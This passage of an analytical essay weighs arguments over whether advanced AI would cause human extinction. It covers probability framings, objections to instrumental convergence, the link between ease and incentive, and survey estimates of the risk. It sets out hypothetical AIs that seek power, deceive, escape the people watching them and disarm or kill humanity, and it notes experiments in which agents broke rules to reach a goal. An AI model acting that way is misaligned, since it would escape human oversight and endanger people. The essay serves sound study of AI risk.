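A list of ways to survive is mathematically the same as a list of steps to disaster, since each step is the failure of one way to survive. But people may answer the two lists differently. Suppose a cautious person gives only a 30% chance to any specific claim about the distant future. If four things must happen for humanity to be destroyed, that person's estimate of destruction is 0.3<sup>4</sup>, or 0.8%. If any one of four things could save humanity, all four must fail for it to be destroyed, and the estimate is 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 24%, about thirty times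 as high.

Carlsmith's calculation counts any route to disaster he has missed as survival, so he calls his estimate a lower bound, whereas Cappelen and colleagues' calculation counts any way to survive they have missed as doom. They accept that one could add a fifth row for other ways of surviving, and they fit some odd cases into the existing four. For example, they count a lasting stalemate between misaligned AIs as a kind of detection and disabling.

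Their method is useful for questioning optimists, who should be able to say what they expect to save humanity. But it doesn't let pessimists assume catastrophe by default. Before asking which safeguards will hold, people need some reason to think that a powerful AI would destroy humanity without safeguards.

### Conflict without destruction

Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, objects that Cappelen and colleagues never supply that reason. He compares powerful AIs to countries, which make long-term plans, favour some people over others and come into serious conflict with some of them. Nobody would conclude from this alone that a powerful country will destroy humanity. Someone would also have to explain how the conflict leads to destruction, for example by describing the country's nuclear weapons and who controls them.

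The comparison makes its logical point well, but using countries as the example may make it too reassuring. Countries consist of people and can't do without them, whereas an AI with enough robots could do without people.

Svarc makes a similar objection about instrumental convergence. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. In the same way, power may be useful to an AI, but this doesn't tell us how much power the AI will seek or what it will give up to get more. Svarc says Cappelen and colleagues need the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is the AI's best plan overall even if doing so destroys humanity. This claim is close to Bensinger's catastrophic instrumental convergence. Svarc calls it much less plausible than ordinary instrumental convergence and says Cappelen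 and colleagues never defend it.

Svarc also examines the evidence Cappelen and colleagues give that current methods can't give AI safe goals. They cite a paper on AI systems that learned the wrong goal despite correct feedback, including a model that learned to ask the user an unnecessary question before doing a sum. The researchers warn that their examples are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because they designed many of them to show it. Cappelen and colleagues also cite a list of alignment failures to criticise reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Svarc points out that half the examples on the list are older than that method.

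This shows that the case for destruction has a gap, but Svarc doesn't try to show that destruction is unlikely. He says that anything we claim about the motives of future AIs is speculation. His criticism of the evidence applies best to older systems. The more recent experiments with agents are stronger evidence that AIs will break rules to achieve a goal, although they don't show that an AI that breaks rules would also destroy humanity.

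### Ease and incentive depend on each other

The ease premise and the incentive premise are not independent. As the threshold calculation showed, an AI usually has something to gain from attacking people only if it is likely to win. Estimating the probability of each premise separately and multiplying would therefore be a mistake.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and the AI could easily kill everyone in 50 of them. It would gain by trying in 45 of those 50, but in only 5 of the other 50, where an attack would probably fail. Each premise is then true in 50 futures. Multiplying 50% by 50% gives a 25% chance that both are true, but the actual chance is 45%, because both are true in 45 futures.

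But an AI with overwhelming power might prefer to disarm people rather than kill them. Suppose this is true in 35 of the 45 futures. Killing everyone is then the AI's best plan in only 10, fewer than half of the 25 that multiplying gives. So treating the premises as independent can understate or overstate the danger, depending on whether the question is about takeover or extinction.

The other steps affect each other too. An AI that is good at deception is more likely both to have bad goals that nobody notices and to escape from people who are watching it. But Cappelen and colleagues argue that an early failure could make later survival more likely, because a serious AI accident might persuade humanity to ban dangerous research. They suggest that some safety work therefore has a hidden disadvantage, because it prevents accidents that could lead to a ban. They don't conclude that people should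 let accidents happen, since an accident would do harm and might not lead to a ban.

### Why people find the core premises easy to accept

Both core premises are conditional, so someone can accept both and still think that nobody will ever build a moderately superhuman AI, or that developers will give it safe goals.

Neither premise requires malice. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the argument about power-seeking doesn't assume consciousness, personhood or humanlike desires. It requires only systems that are very good at tasks useful for gaining power. They also note that AIs might gain power through sheer numbers or because people hand it to them, as when an army puts AI in charge of its drones. These additional routes make it more plausible that AIs could become powerful, but controlling some drones falls far short of being able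 to kill everyone.

People also know of many cases in which a stronger group harmed a weaker one without hating it. Dung mentions gorillas, whose numbers fell because people wanted the land, though nobody set out to reduce them. The fate of chimpanzees also depends largely on humans, which writers often attribute to human intelligence.

Carlsmith finds such comparisons suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to shape human evolution, whereas people will control much of how AIs are made. And gorillas still exist, so the comparison is better evidence that humans would lose power than that they would go extinct.

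The wording of the incentive premise also makes it easier to accept. Most people would agree that a powerful AI would have some reason to remove humans, just as an employee has some reason to skip work on a sunny day. The argument for extinction needs the stronger claim that this reason outweighs all the others.

### Who rejects what

Carlsmith accepts that capable planning agents would by default have an incentive to gain power and could be very dangerous. In 2021 he still thought catastrophe by 2070 was unlikely, because developers might manage to build safe systems and people might correct their mistakes in time. Tarsney thinks most goals would give an AI a reason to seek nearly absolute power if it had a good chance of getting it. But in his review of Carlsmith's six steps, he gave only a 50% chance that safety would be much harder and a 40% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. Christiano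 grants that AIs could take over and that many people might die, but doubts that an AI that had already taken over would gain enough from killing everyone to do it.

Some people who seem to reject a premise are instead rejecting a condition of the argument, such as that superhuman AI will be built. Someone who expects AI progress to stall well short of human ability rejects neither core premise, because both are about an AI that this person thinks will never exist.

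Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects the incentive premise. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate one another because evolution gave them instincts for survival and competition, which AI doesn't have. Carlsmith lists their objection among those he tried to take into account. The usual reply is that Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged without having any survival instinct. So LeCun and Zador's argument works better against the idea that AIs will want power for its own sake than that they will find it useful.

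Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this makes AIs likely to pursue it to the point of catastrophe. The RAND study comes closest to rejecting the ease premise, since it found extinction very hard to bring about, though not impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt this premise, because they think people can limit how much power AI systems get.

Others doubt that the incentive premise is relevant. Bales and colleagues report the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that safety depends on the particular goals that future AIs have, not on most possible goals. They think both sides should pay more attention to which goals AIs are likely to develop. They also mention the researcher Eric Drexler's argument that people could build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind.

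### What the surveys measure

Estimates of the chance of extinction do not show whether people accept the two core premises. A researcher who accepts both but expects developers to make AI safe might put the chance at 1%, and so might one who rejects both. Most surveys also ask about more than extinction.

In 2023, AI Impacts carried out the most widely quoted survey, asking 2,778 AI researchers several versions of a question about extinction. In one version, researchers gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so these answers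 are dated.

Here is how they compare with other results:

| Who answered | What the question covered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience at a Harvard event, before it began | Nearly the same | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | The same | 10% |
| Superforecasters in a tournament | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
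| Experts in the same tournament | The same | 12% |

The Harvard audience's answers were far higher than the researchers', but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are likely to worry about it. The organisers also changed the question slightly and asked it more than two years later.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a survey of 241 models from 33 developers. Their answers are not independent opinions, because the models learned from much of the same text, including people's published estimates of this risk.

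In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed even when they answered the same question. Scott Alexander notes in *The Extinction Tournament* that participants thought AI was more likely than any other cause to kill literally everyone, perhaps because it could hunt down survivors. Alexander himself had put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, had put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 16%. Ord's figure is about sixteen times the superforecasters' estimate for all causes and two and a half times the experts'.

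Survey results can depend as much on how disaster is defined as on who is asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. Such a chance is not necessarily worse than a 5% chance of extinction, because the examples of a catastrophe included financial losses of over $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina caused about one and a half times that much in losses.

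Forecasts also depend on small changes in wording. In the 2023 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. For automating every occupation, which is almost the same thing, the date was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns about such effects and adds that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

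Public statements and personal estimates are even harder to compare. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People could sign it whether they put that risk at 1% or 90%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes two individual estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but didn't say by when. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

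Another study by the Forecasting Research Institute addresses the premises more directly. It brought together people worried about AI and sceptics, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the most important questions for the worried group tended to be about alignment, or whether developers can give AIs the goals they intend. The sceptics most wanted to know whether lethal new technologies would appear and whether AIs would show harmful power-seeking. These two questions are close to the ease premise and the incentive premise. The sceptics' doubts were therefore largely about the core of the argument, while the worried group was less sure whether developers could keep an AI from having dangerous goals. In many cases, answering one group's questions would not have persuaded the other.
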